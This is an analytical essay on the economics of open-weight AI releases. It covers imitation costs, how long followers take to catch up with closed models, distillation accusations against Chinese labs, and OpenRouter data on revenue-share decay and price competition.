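Companies have long competed with cheaper imitations, and economists have measured how much cheaper they are. *Imitation Costs and Patents* (Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, 1981) used data from firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries to compare the cost of legally imitating 48 new products with what the innovators had spent. Both figures covered costs from applied research through design and factory equipment to the start of marketing. Rivals had already imitated 34 of the products, and the innovating firms supplied estimates for the other 14.

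On average, imitation cost about 65 percent as much as innovation and took about 70 percent as long. In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, Mansfield stressed that the relative cost varied widely between products. For about half, imitation cost either less than 40 percent or more than 90 percent as much as innovation. For about one in seven, it cost at least as much, often because the innovator had specialized experience that rivals lacked and that its patents didn't reveal.

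A host's cost is far below this range. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab spends $200 million on research and $10 million on its first servers, and a host downloads the weights and buys the same servers. The host's cost is then about 5 percent of the lab's. Cursor's cost is near the upper end of the range, since it paid for 85 percent of the computing in Composer 2.5. A lab that reads a technical report and then trains its own model may save even less on the final run. In Scherer's (2015) discussion of imitation, airliners are the extreme case, because a follower may have to spend as much money and time as the original manufacturer.

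Drugs are a closer match for published weights. Mansfield noted that without a patent, rivals could often work out a new drug's composition and start producing it quickly and cheaply. Firms estimated that patents raised the cost of imitation by about 30 percent for drugs, but only about 7 percent for electronics and machinery. Even so, rivals copied 60 percent of the successful patented products in the sample within four years.

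Mansfield concluded that innovators routinely introduced products that others could copy for two-thirds of the cost or less, mostly because they expected to profit anyway. This suggests that cheap imitation does not always stop research. But the study covered only products that firms introduced, so it missed any they had abandoned for fear of being copied. Imitators also needed considerable time, which left the innovator as the only seller for a while. A lab that publishes its weights gives up most of that time.

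### What the developer keeps

A model's weights don't show how the lab produced them, so someone who wants to build a better model has to rediscover how the lab filtered its data, built its practice tasks and ruled out failed designs, or hire people who know. The data alone can be expensive. Lambert wrote that Anthropic's data budgets run to billions of dollars.

Scherer observed that innovators can keep production methods secret more easily than products. A lab that publishes a model's weights without its training code and data reveals the product but keeps much of the production method secret.

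The method may also hold its value longer than the model. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracks weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between models. It estimates that a frontier model's share of revenue falls by 96 percent in a year, while the capability its developer carries into later models loses 39 to 50 percent of its value a year (0.5 to 0.7 log points). A lab that publishes a model therefore gives away an asset that would soon have lost most of its market share and keeps the capability, which lasts longer.

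That comparison has limits. The market grew so fast that the typical frontier model still on sale after a year earned about as much as before, even though its share fell. OpenRouter's customers also switch more readily than large companies with negotiated contracts. And no developer discloses how much of its spending goes into a particular model and how much into lasting capability, so the study can't show what fraction of a lab's investment becomes available to others through publication.

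Recipients do gain some of the longer-lived asset when they use published weights as a base, as Cursor did for two successive models. They then depend on the publisher for the next base, unless another lab releases one or they train it themselves. Thompson noted that Alibaba stopped publishing the weights of its leading models earlier in 2026, then reversed that decision in July. In the meantime, a company that had built its products on Alibaba's Qwen models would have had to keep using an aging model or find another base.

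A company that downloads a model's weights doesn't get the developer's customers either. Thompson thought that buyers in July 2026 specifically wanted Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and were much less interested in weaker ones. Mansfield likewise found that a well-known brand sometimes discouraged imitators that could have copied the product cheaply. This protection is weakest against cloud companies, which already have their own customers. Amazon sells both GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 through its Bedrock service, so a business that already buys Sol there can try K3 without finding a new supplier.

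## How fast rivals catch up when nothing is published

Keeping weights private stops hosting companies from selling a lab's model, but it doesn't stop a rival from building one just as good. Critics of the argument that open release weakens the incentive to invest conclude that a lab that releases its weights loses only the time it would have had before rivals caught up. If they would have caught up within weeks anyway, the lab loses very little.

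### What a release costs when followers are coming anyway

In the worked example, the lab needs to recover $3 billion. It earns $1.2 billion plus $300 million for each month it has the model to itself, so publishing at launch costs it $300 million for every month rivals would otherwise have needed to catch up.

Suppose followers would need seven months to catch up. With private weights, the lab earns $3.3 billion and makes a $300 million profit. Publishing at launch costs it $2.1 billion, which leaves a $1.8 billion loss. If followers would need only two months, publishing costs $600 million, but the project loses $1.2 billion even with private weights and $1.8 billion with published ones.

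Fast followers therefore weaken both the case against publishing and the case for investing. If rivals can match everything within two months, a release hardly matters, but the lab in the example should never have started the project. A release at launch can turn a good investment into a bad one only if followers would otherwise need more than six months, which is the lab's break-even period. If the lab expects followers after month 7, it can instead publish after month 6 and still recover its costs.

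The calculation assumes that the lab's margin falls to $100 million a month whoever the competitor is. A single closed follower may reduce the margin less than a dozen hosts selling the same model. If the lab still made $200 million a month after such a follower arrived at the end of month 2, it would earn $2.8 billion with private weights. Publishing would then cost it $1.6 billion instead of $600 million.

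### Measured lags

Raschka measured the lag for several prominent open-weight models. For each one, he measured the time from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high to the day the open model's weights became public. He used an Artificial Analysis index that keeps the same scale over time, because the firm's main index changes its tests between versions.

| Open-weight model | Weights published | Days behind closed models |
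| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

The lags for these five releases show no steady trend. Each is also measured at release, when the lag is smallest, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind on December 3.

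A lab deciding whether to invest needs to know how long its own model will stay unmatched, which can be longer than these lags. K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 after 64 days. But by Raschka's dates, the earlier Claude Fable 5 came out around June 9, Kimi K3 fell short of its score in July, and K3.1 Pro reached that score in November. Fable 5 may therefore have stayed ahead of every open-weight model for as long as 148 days. With the example's invented margins, publishing at launch would cost about $630 million if rivals would otherwise need 64 days to catch up, and about $1.5 billion if they would need 148. Both periods are shorter than the six months the example's lab needs to break even.

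A short lag can also coincide with a large difference in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found in June 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, a closed model only 3.4 months older. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index, while Fable 5 had just scored 60.

For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. It then found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are estimates, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up with a closed model if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5 percent of the resamples.

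By that test, the lag averaged four months, or six if the open-weight model's score itself has to be higher. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when Moonshot released it on April 20, 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so K2.6 had not caught up on the stricter test, even though the two scores' uncertainty ranges overlap widely.

Researchers disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. It seems to have grown slightly since Epoch AI's earlier estimate, which was three months for January 2023 to October 2025. Mozilla estimated a lag of about 4.4 months using tests by METR, an independent evaluator that measures the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. For closed models, this length doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead means they can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long. For open-weight models, it doubles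 every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months, though Mozilla calls its calculation simplified.

Some abilities take longer to match. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities and by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. A closed lab may therefore keep its lead among customers who need those abilities after losing it among others. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* gives an average lag of about seven months since 2023, but that figure compares Chinese models with American ones, not open-weight models with closed ones.

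### What the scores leave out

Customers may not treat two models with equal scores as equal. Epoch AI warns that its estimate may understate the lag, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert wrote that closed models are usually more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores, especially for people who keep giving them new kinds of problems. When Moonshot launched K3, it conceded that the model had "a noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, as quoted in Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

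In Mozilla's comparison, the gap between K3 and Fable 5 was largest on professional knowledge work, where Fable 5 led by 92 Elo points. That lead corresponds to winning about 63 percent of head-to-head comparisons.

DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind on Raschka's measure, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used it for economically valuable work. They consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. If they are right, R1 did little to end any lab's exclusive period, and a similar lag in 2026 costs a closed lab more than it did in 2025.

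Raschka and Epoch AI note that labs may have had better models they hadn't released. Unreleased models don't change the calculation of a lab's margin much, since a lab earns money from an exclusive period only while the model is on sale. But a stronger model in reserve has some value, because the lab can release it when rivals catch up and start a new exclusive period.

### Closed rivals

Other closed labs often catch up before open-weight labs do. In early 2026, four companies released models with similar scores in Epoch AI's data, and all four kept the weights private. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 (155.3) and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex (155.9) on February 5. Google followed two weeks later with Gemini 3.1 Pro (156.6), and Meta released Muse Spark (155.1) on April 8. Each score is well within the uncertainty ranges of the others.

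These labs were working on similar problems at the same time, and each paid for its own research. They can't have copied one another in two weeks. But by the end of February, a customer who wanted that level of general ability could choose among three suppliers. On general benchmarks, the leading closed labs had almost no exclusive period to lose. They may still have had one for particular uses, such as coding, where buyers notice differences that don't show up in a combined score.

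Money alone doesn't guarantee that a company will catch up quickly. In his Interconnects essay on K3, Lambert ranked Google and Meta below Moonshot on peak model performance in July 2026, although he described the two companies' cash flows as the largest in business history.

### How followers learn from a closed model

A follower can learn a good deal without the leader's weights, because much of the useful knowledge is in papers anyone can read. For instance, the attention method in K3 builds on published academic work. Moonshot says that its design changes, together with better data and training methods, made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to train as K2.

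Employees who change jobs carry knowledge that never appears in papers, such as which experiments failed. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Outsiders can't tell how much of a rival's progress comes from such hires.

A follower also benefits from knowing that something can be done. On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The company didn't publish its training method, but the release showed that the approach worked and was worth copying. R1 came out 130 days later. Lambert said of R1 that a Chinese lab had switched to reasoning models very quickly and released one sooner than many American companies.

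Lambert argued that a lab which concentrates on catching up also spends less than one trying to invent the next approach. "This catch-up is cheaper," he wrote. Epoch AI's estimates of the computation in final training runs fit his claim:

| Model | Released | Index score | Training operations (trillion trillion) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 147.4 | 500 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 150.0 | 66 |
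| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 4.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.8 |

Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about one-eleventh of the computation. However, Epoch AI labels its computation estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, and none of the figures include experiments. Following a leader can't be the only reason for such differences in computation, because Grok 4 took nearly eight times as much as GPT-5 and scored lower, and both came from leading American companies.

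Lambert gave other reasons why Chinese labs do so much with so little money. They may pay researchers less, and they have had fewer customers to serve, which has left more of their chips free for training. He had also heard that they obtained substantial computing power by getting around American export controls. He doubted that anyone outside the labs would learn how much each factor contributes. The evidence supports the claim that catching up costs less than leading, but doesn't show how much less.

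### Distillation through paid interfaces

A follower can also buy access to a closed model and learn from its answers. In distillation, a lab sends the model many prompts, records the responses, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The lab can also have the closed model grade the new model's work or write practice tasks for it. Labs routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper versions. American labs object when competitors distill their models without permission, and Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China.

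Distillation lets a rival start catching up as soon as a model goes on sale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese labs of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

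In June, Anthropic sent American lawmakers a letter accusing Alibaba of another 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. According to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026), the letter said such campaigns turn hundreds of billions of dollars of American investment into a subsidy for competitors. Others make the same complaint about open weights, but here the lab has published nothing.

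The numbers grew again in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). The daily averages in the last column are calculated from its totals.

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges attributed to the lab | Average per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
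| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Other accusations included fewer figures. In February, OpenAI told a U.S. House committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions to collect model outputs, and Google reported similar attempts against Gemini. American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of model distillation in a September 8 advisory, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). On September 30, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

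Companies outside China also distill rivals' models. In testimony quoted by dshr (2026), Elon Musk was asked whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to train Grok and answered "Partly." He also said that AI companies generally do this. Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese company SenseTime, made the same point to Chen and Zhang (2026) in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, and called the accusation against Alibaba an attempt to hold back China's progress.

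The exchanges cost little compared with frontier research. At a guessed list price of 10 cents each, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have cost about $15 million. Uren reports that resellers in China charge 70 to 90 percent less than official prices, which would reduce the total to between $1.5 million and $4.5 million. The buyer still has to build and train a model that can use the answers, so distillation avoids only part of the research cost.

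The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a follower gained, because some of the traffic may not have been used for training. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot secretly used Claude to answer almost 300,000 requests from Moonshot's customers over ten days, and that it saved at least some of the exchanges. It also says that Alibaba used Claude for engineering work on Alibaba's internal systems. In its own experiments, Anthropic found that distillation can bring large gains from fewer exchanges than these labs collected, but it did not publish an estimate of how much any Chinese model had improved. Just Security, which favors sanctions against the labs, accepts that outsiders would struggle to measure such gains.

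A closed lab can reduce distillation by restricting who can use its model. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. But a lab that withholds a model from most customers gives up most of the sales that an exclusive period is supposed to bring. Uren doubts that anything short of an outright ban on access would stop the resale of access, because students, programmers and hobbyists buy from the same resellers as the labs that distill models.

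### Whether distillation explains Kimi K3

Kimi K3 is the best test of how much distillation matters, because it came so close to the frontier and several people accused Moonshot of distilling. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made the accusation within days of the launch. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the same day that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had used OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

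Lambert thought distillation contributed relatively little, if anything, to K3. He attributed the model to steady work on data, architecture and training environments, the same problems that OpenAI and Anthropic work on. Ball held a similar view, and his employer makes it somewhat more credible, because OpenAI would benefit if people saw Moonshot as a copier.

Mowshowitz thought that distillation from Claude clearly contributed to K3's ability but was "nothing close to the whole story." After discounting K3's benchmark scores somewhat, he found its ability roughly what one would expect from a Kimi model with 2.8 trillion weights. An unofficial estimate also placed K3 exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models in Epoch AI's index, so it needed no special explanation. He guessed that Moonshot had distilled mostly from Claude Fable, but Anthropic later said that the Moonshot requests it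 traced went overwhelmingly to the Opus models.

However, The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* notes that K3 was far behind the frontier in mathematics and in a British test of cyber capabilities, and suggests that such gaps could be a sign of distillation. A model trained on another's answers might do well on the kinds of task those answers covered and poorly on others. In February, Anthropic said that Moonshot had targeted coding, data analysis and the use of tools, which are among K3's strengths. But Moonshot may have focused its own work on the same areas because customers pay for them.

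Lambert, Ball and Mowshowitz all wrote in July, before Anthropic attributed 23 million exchanges to Moonshot. That total makes it more likely that distillation helped more than Lambert allowed. But the count runs to the end of July, and Moonshot unveiled K3 on July 16, so some of the exchanges came too late to affect the model. Distillation probably made K3 better or cheaper to build, but Moonshot probably did most of the work itself. If so, blocking distillation would lengthen the lag only somewhat.

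### How earlier releases shorten the lag

All these lags come from a period in which labs had been publishing weights and methods for years. Supporters of the argument can reply that followers catch up quickly partly because of those releases. If so, the lag would be longer without publication, and a calculation based on the observed lag would understate how much open release weakens the incentive to invest.

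There is good evidence that open releases help followers. Willison (2025) quotes Lambert as saying that some Chinese labs started building foundation models only after DeepSeek's success, and that many companies needed just six months to get near the best open-weight models. Cursor built two successive coding models on Kimi K2.5, and Morningstar reports that the American startup Thinking Machines used K2.5's outputs in making its model, Inkling. Someone who distills a published model can run it privately, so they don't need fraudulent accounts and no seller can cut off their access.

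In the example, suppose followers catch up after four months, but would have needed seven if no lab had ever published anything. With private weights, the lab earns $2.4 billion, which is $600 million less than the project cost. Without the earlier releases, it would have earned $3.3 billion, for a profit of $300 million. Other labs' past openness therefore cost it $900 million and turned a profit into a loss, even though it published nothing itself.

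The right lag depends on the decision. A single lab choosing whether to publish one model can't undo earlier releases, so the observed lag of four months is about right for it, and publishing at launch costs it $1.2 billion. The lab should also count any help the release gives rivals in catching up with its next model. Someone asking how publication affects research across the whole industry needs the lag when nothing is published. Nobody has measured that lag, and the seven months used here is an invented figure.

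If nothing were published, followers might not lag much further behind than they do now. They would still have distillation, new hires and the knowledge of what is possible. Leaders also learn from open research, so both groups might slow down without it, and the lag between them might change little. The near-ties among closed labs in early 2026 suggest that rivals with enough money and talent can keep pace without one another's weights, though those labs could also draw on years of published research.

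## What open models do to prices and revenue

In the worked example, which uses invented figures, the lab's monthly margin dropped from $400 million to $100 million once equivalent products went on sale. The argument's third premise is that competition pushes the price toward serving cost when several companies sell the same capability, which is a reason to expect such a drop. Sales data from the marketplace OpenRouter partly support this premise. Hosts selling the same open-weight model undercut one another and its developer. When different models compete, customers mostly leave for something newer while the old model's price stays the same, which also reduces the lab's revenue.

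### Hosts selling the same model

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) uses daily prices and usage from OpenRouter between May and September 2025. Sixteen companies sold DeepSeek-V3, but only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold GPT-5. Extra sellers made no difference to the price of a closed model, because they were licensed partners. For example, all five services that offered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 charged the same price. Open models with more sellers tended to be cheaper, though the correlation was weak (−0.23) and may arise because small models that cost little to serve attract more sellers.

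A more direct test compares a developer's price for its own open-weight model with the cheapest host's price for the same weights. Zhang and colleagues did this for 43 models with at least two outside hosts. The developer usually charged more, at the median 3.7 times as much as the cheapest host. Alibaba charged about six times as much and Mistral about three times, while Moonshot and DeepSeek stayed within 25 percent of the cheapest host's price.

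A lab earns little from a high list price if customers buy its model from other hosts. According to Zhang and colleagues, outside hosts collect most of the revenue that open-weight models earn on OpenRouter. The premise therefore holds up well for a lab that publishes its weights, because other companies sell the model for less and take most of the sales, at least among customers who can easily choose their supplier.

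Prices can also rise after publication. DeepSeek nearly quadrupled its price for V4 Flash at the end of August 2026, and Zhang and colleagues describe the earlier price as a launch promotion. If the promotional price was below serving cost, the premise also predicts a rise toward serving cost.

### How quickly a model loses its share of revenue

The argument also concerns closed models whose rivals are different products. To study these, Zhang and colleagues reconstructed OpenRouter's weekly sales from 437 archived copies of its public rankings and, for the latest months, its official data feed. The data cover 358 models from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026. They estimated each model's weekly revenue by multiplying its tokens by its posted price, then calculated its share of the revenue of all paid models that week.

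A model counted as frontier if its capability was in the top tenth of those available when it came out, and 62 models qualified. The median frontier model lost half of its revenue share within twelve weeks, three quarters within twenty weeks and 96 percent within a year, counting from four weeks after release to give customers time to adopt the model.

The decline was fastest in programming, which accounts for half of the tokens that OpenRouter classifies by use. A frontier model's share of programming tokens halved in nine weeks. In role-play, the share took about seven months to halve, and in translation it did not decline.

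Prices of models already on sale hardly moved. Developers changed a model's list price in only 3.5 percent of the weeks it was on sale, and on heavily used models they raised prices about as often as they cut them. Yet the price of a given level of capability fell by 71 percent a year, because new models offered more for the money. GPT-4o, for instance, reached 18 percent of OpenRouter's paid revenue but was below 1 percent a year after its launch, and its price changed only once in that time. During its life, other developers released 74 models of similar or greater capability.

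DeepSeek's releases in the winter of 2024–25 were a harder test of whether cheap open-weight models force rivals to cut prices, because V3 and R1 cost about a tenth as much as the established models. Zhang and colleagues found 17 price cuts among 246 paid models in the eight weeks after January 20, 2025. Five of those were on DeepSeek's own models and three were on Meta's. Price changes of any kind were less frequent than at other times. Prices did adjust slightly, as the models that had been most expensive relative to V3 became 9 percent cheaper on average and the least expensive became 5 percent more expensive.

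### Why customers leave

Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of demand. Each buyer compares the available AI models on capability and price, plus a personal element for how well each suits the buyer's own work, and picks the best. A model's share therefore depends on how it compares with everything else on sale that week. Its weights never change, but its share falls as the alternatives improve. If prices stay constant and rivals keep pace with the frontier, the rate of decline is

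rate of decline = θ × (1 − s) × g

Here θ measures how strongly buyers respond to capability, and is estimated at 2.74. The model's own share of the market, s, is estimated at 0.016 for the average frontier model. The frontier's improvement in a year, g, is estimated at 1.03. Capability is measured in standard deviations across the models on sale. Multiplying θ, 1 − s and g gives 2.74 × 0.984 × 1.03, or about 2.78 log points a year.

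A decline of x log points multiplies the share by e<sup>−x</sup>, where e is about 2.718, so a decline of one log point leaves 37 percent of the original share and a decline of 2.78 leaves about 6 percent. The measured loss to other products was 2.56 log points, which leaves about 8 percent. The formula also predicted the speed of decline reasonably well across twelve kinds of use, with translation as the clear exception.

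Price matters much less than capability in these estimates. A lead of one standard deviation, roughly a year of frontier progress, multiplies a model's share by about 15 relative to the alternatives, while halving the price multiplies it by only 1.6. A lab that halved its price would therefore sell 60 percent more tokens but bring in about 20 percent less revenue, and it would also have to pay to serve the extra tokens. That would explain why labs release new models instead of discounting old ones.

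However, the estimate of price sensitivity is the weakest part of the analysis. Expensive models may have advantages that benchmarks miss, which would make buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. Other methods in the same study give higher estimates, and the highest implies that halving a model's price would roughly quadruple its relative share.

Zhang and colleagues traced where each frontier model's lost token share went over the following year, for the 28 models still on sale at the end of it. Newer models from other developers accounted for 84 percent of the loss, the developer's own newer models for 14 percent, and price changes on older models for almost none. The estimate for rivals ranges from 68 to 90 percent under most other reasonable assumptions. If customers prefer to stay with one developer, its own newer models account for about a third of the loss, but rivals still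 account for more.

These results don't isolate the effect of open weights, because "rivals" includes every other developer, closed or open. Closed models earned about 96 percent of OpenRouter's revenue in mid-2025, by Nagle and Yue's count, so nearly all the revenue that moved between models around then must have gone from one closed model to another. A lab's own releases can also take revenue from its older models just as abruptly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet held more than 80 percent of paid revenue in early 2025 and lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of Anthropic releasing its successor, though rivals also released comparable models in those weeks.

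The finding that price competition took almost nothing is also narrow, because it covers only price changes on models already on sale. If a new open-weight model wins customers because it costs a tenth as much, the study attributes its gains to a newer rival rather than to price competition. The study therefore shows that established sellers rarely compete on price, but leaves open whether cheap newcomers harm them.

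### Earning back a training run

A model that loses its share this fast has to earn its cost early. Zhang and colleagues take a model's revenue four weeks after release, expressed as an annual rate, and calculate how many years of revenue at that rate its whole life is worth. The answer depends on how fast the market grows, because a smaller share of a bigger market can still bring in money. They discount later revenue at 10 percent a year. The model pays for itself if

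margin rate × years of revenue × annual rate ≥ development cost

If market revenue grows 2.7-fold a year, a model's lifetime revenue equals 0.53 years of revenue at its early rate. A model that cost $500 million and earns a margin of 60 percent of revenue therefore needs an early rate of $500 million ÷ (0.6 × 0.53), or about $1.57 billion a year, to recover its cost. It must reach that rate, about $131 million a month, within a month of launch.

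| Yearly growth in market revenue | Lifetime revenue, in years at the early rate | Early annual rate needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.40 | $2.1 billion |
| 2.7-fold | 0.53 | $1.6 billion |
| 4.5-fold | 0.65 | $1.3 billion |
| 12.6-fold | 1.20 | $0.7 billion |

OpenRouter's growth corresponds to the last row. The middle rows are closer to the growth in OpenAI's and Anthropic's total revenue, so they are a better guide for a large lab.

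The lab in the worked example spent $3 billion and earned a margin of $400 million a month while it had no equivalent rival. At a 60 percent margin, that means revenue of $8 billion a year. If its share then declined at the measured rate, it would earn about $2.5 billion over the model's life with 2.7-fold market growth, or $3.1 billion with 4.5-fold growth. Either amount would roughly cover what it spent, but both are below the $4.8 billion it would have earned with no rivals. A succession of closed rivals could produce the same decline without anyone publishing weights.

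Zhang and colleagues put the lifetime margins of ten closed models at between 0.1 and 28 times the cost of their final training runs, with a median of 2.6, though most of the cost estimates are rough. The typical model therefore earns more than enough to cover its final run. But total spending on research computing at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 was more than ten times the estimated cost of the final runs behind that year's releases. The study argues that labs keep investing because they build several models on one base and retain the underlying capability, which outlasts the individual models. The payback condition therefore applies to the whole series rather than to each model.

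### How much of the pressure comes from open weights

An appendix to the study tries to isolate the effect of open-weight models. Between early 2024 and spring 2026, the gap in capability between the frontier and the best open-weight model shrank from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations. In Zhang and colleagues' demand model, a narrowing of that size raises the share of buyers who choose the open-weight alternative from 19 to 39 percent. The competitive pressure that open weights put on closed models then rises from 0.53 to 1.09 log points a year.

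If every closed lab stopped improving its models while open-weight developers kept improving theirs at the old rate of frontier progress, each closed lab would lose 41 percent of its share in a year at the lower figure and 66 percent at the higher one.

This is a calculation within a model, and nobody has observed such a change. The 19 percent comes from the end of the period, when most of the narrowing had already happened, so the result is better read as the effect of a second narrowing of the same size. The theory treats the alternative as an open-weight model sold at serving cost, but the 19 percent is the combined share of free versions, models without benchmark scores and many little-used models. Paid open-weight models such as DeepSeek-V3 count among the ordinary rivals instead. The share of that mixed category fell from an average of 27 percent before mid-2025 to 15 percent afterwards,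 while open-weight models were catching up.

The increase also should not be added to the 2.78 log points that a frontier model already loses each year, because that total assumes that all alternatives improve at the frontier's pace. If open-weight models take more of the market, closed rivals have less, and the total barely changes. Better open weights mainly raise the minimum rate of decline, which would apply even if the closed labs slowed down together.

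The one-time loss of customers may matter more to a lab's budget. When the alternative's share rises from 19 to 39 percent, everyone else's combined share falls from 81 to 61 percent, a drop of about a quarter. Suppose a lab spent $500 million on a model and would just break even with starting revenue of $1.57 billion a year. If its price and margin rate stayed the same, its starting revenue would fall to $1.18 billion a year, and it would recover only $376 million of the $500 million. If the demand model describes buyers correctly, this loss would substantially reduce the incentive to invest.

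### Buyers who can switch easily

OpenRouter's customers are a poor sample of the market. They reach every model through one connection and can switch by changing a single line of text. Most are building applications, and many already use several models. The sample mostly leaves out large companies with negotiated contracts and people who use ChatGPT or Claude through the labs' own products. In *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, Eastwood quotes Nagle as saying that the service attracts users who are more willing than most to try open models, because its purpose is to let them swap models.

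Zhang and colleagues estimate that even there, buyers take about five and a half weeks to complete half of their eventual response to a new model, because they have to test it on their own work and adapt their software. Companies with more complicated systems presumably take longer, so the measured decline is probably faster than the decline among a lab's business customers as a whole. It may be about right for consumer products, where the lab moves everyone to its new model on release day.

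Nagle and Yue found that closed models processed about 80 percent of OpenRouter's tokens from May to September 2025, although they cost about six times as much per token on average. This is surprising because customers can switch models so easily. In one week in September, Anthropic's models brought in $2.7 million through the marketplace, while DeepSeek's, the highest-earning open models, brought in $76,000.

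Differences in quality explain some of this, since open models scored about 90 percent as high as closed ones on a test of graduate-level science. But buyers often chose closed models that looked worse on every measure Nagle and Yue could observe. For example, Alibaba's Qwen 235B beat GPT-4.1 on science and coding tests and cost $0.18 per million tokens, while GPT-4.1 cost $2.00, but buyers used GPT-4.1 far more. Among models with similar prices and scores, open ones processed 63 to 88 percent fewer tokens, although the difference was not statistically significant in every version of the analysis. If buyers had always switched to a cheaper open model with a better score, the average price they paid would have fallen by about 70 percent.

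Nagle gave Eastwood several reasons why companies stay with closed models. They build software around a particular model, so switching costs money in the short run even where it would save money later. Some worry about reliability, regulation or security. Others wrongly believe that using an open model exposes their data. Lambert wrote in Interconnects in June 2026 that many businesses wanted to switch but that open models still struggled with unfamiliar tasks.

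Nagle and Yue also estimated that if open models had not existed and their users had bought the cheapest closed model of at least equal quality, spending on OpenRouter would have risen by only 1.0 to 3.5 percent. The increase is small partly because many open models already had cheaper closed competitors, such as Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. Closed labs would have collected this increase plus the roughly 4 percent of spending that went to open models, so their revenue there would have been higher by perhaps 5 to 8 percent of the market. This direct loss of sales is minor, but the calculation holds closed models' prices fixed, so it leaves out any discounts that labs gave because open models existed.

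### The shift in 2026

Open models' share of tokens rose sharply in 2026. Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* reports that Chinese open models went from a small fraction of OpenRouter's usage in March to more than half by summer. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reports that Chinese open models held the top five places by weekly tokens in mid-July. By November, open-weight models had 71.7 percent of OpenRouter's tokens, up from 26.8 percent a year earlier. That figure comes from SnipVote's *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces* (2026), an AI-written digest of a company blog post, but it fits the other evidence.

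A few very cheap models account for much of the token volume. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for early December put one version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash first with 77.8 trillion tokens in a week, six times as many as the next model. Claude Opus 5.5 was fourth, behind models from DeepSeek and Z.ai.

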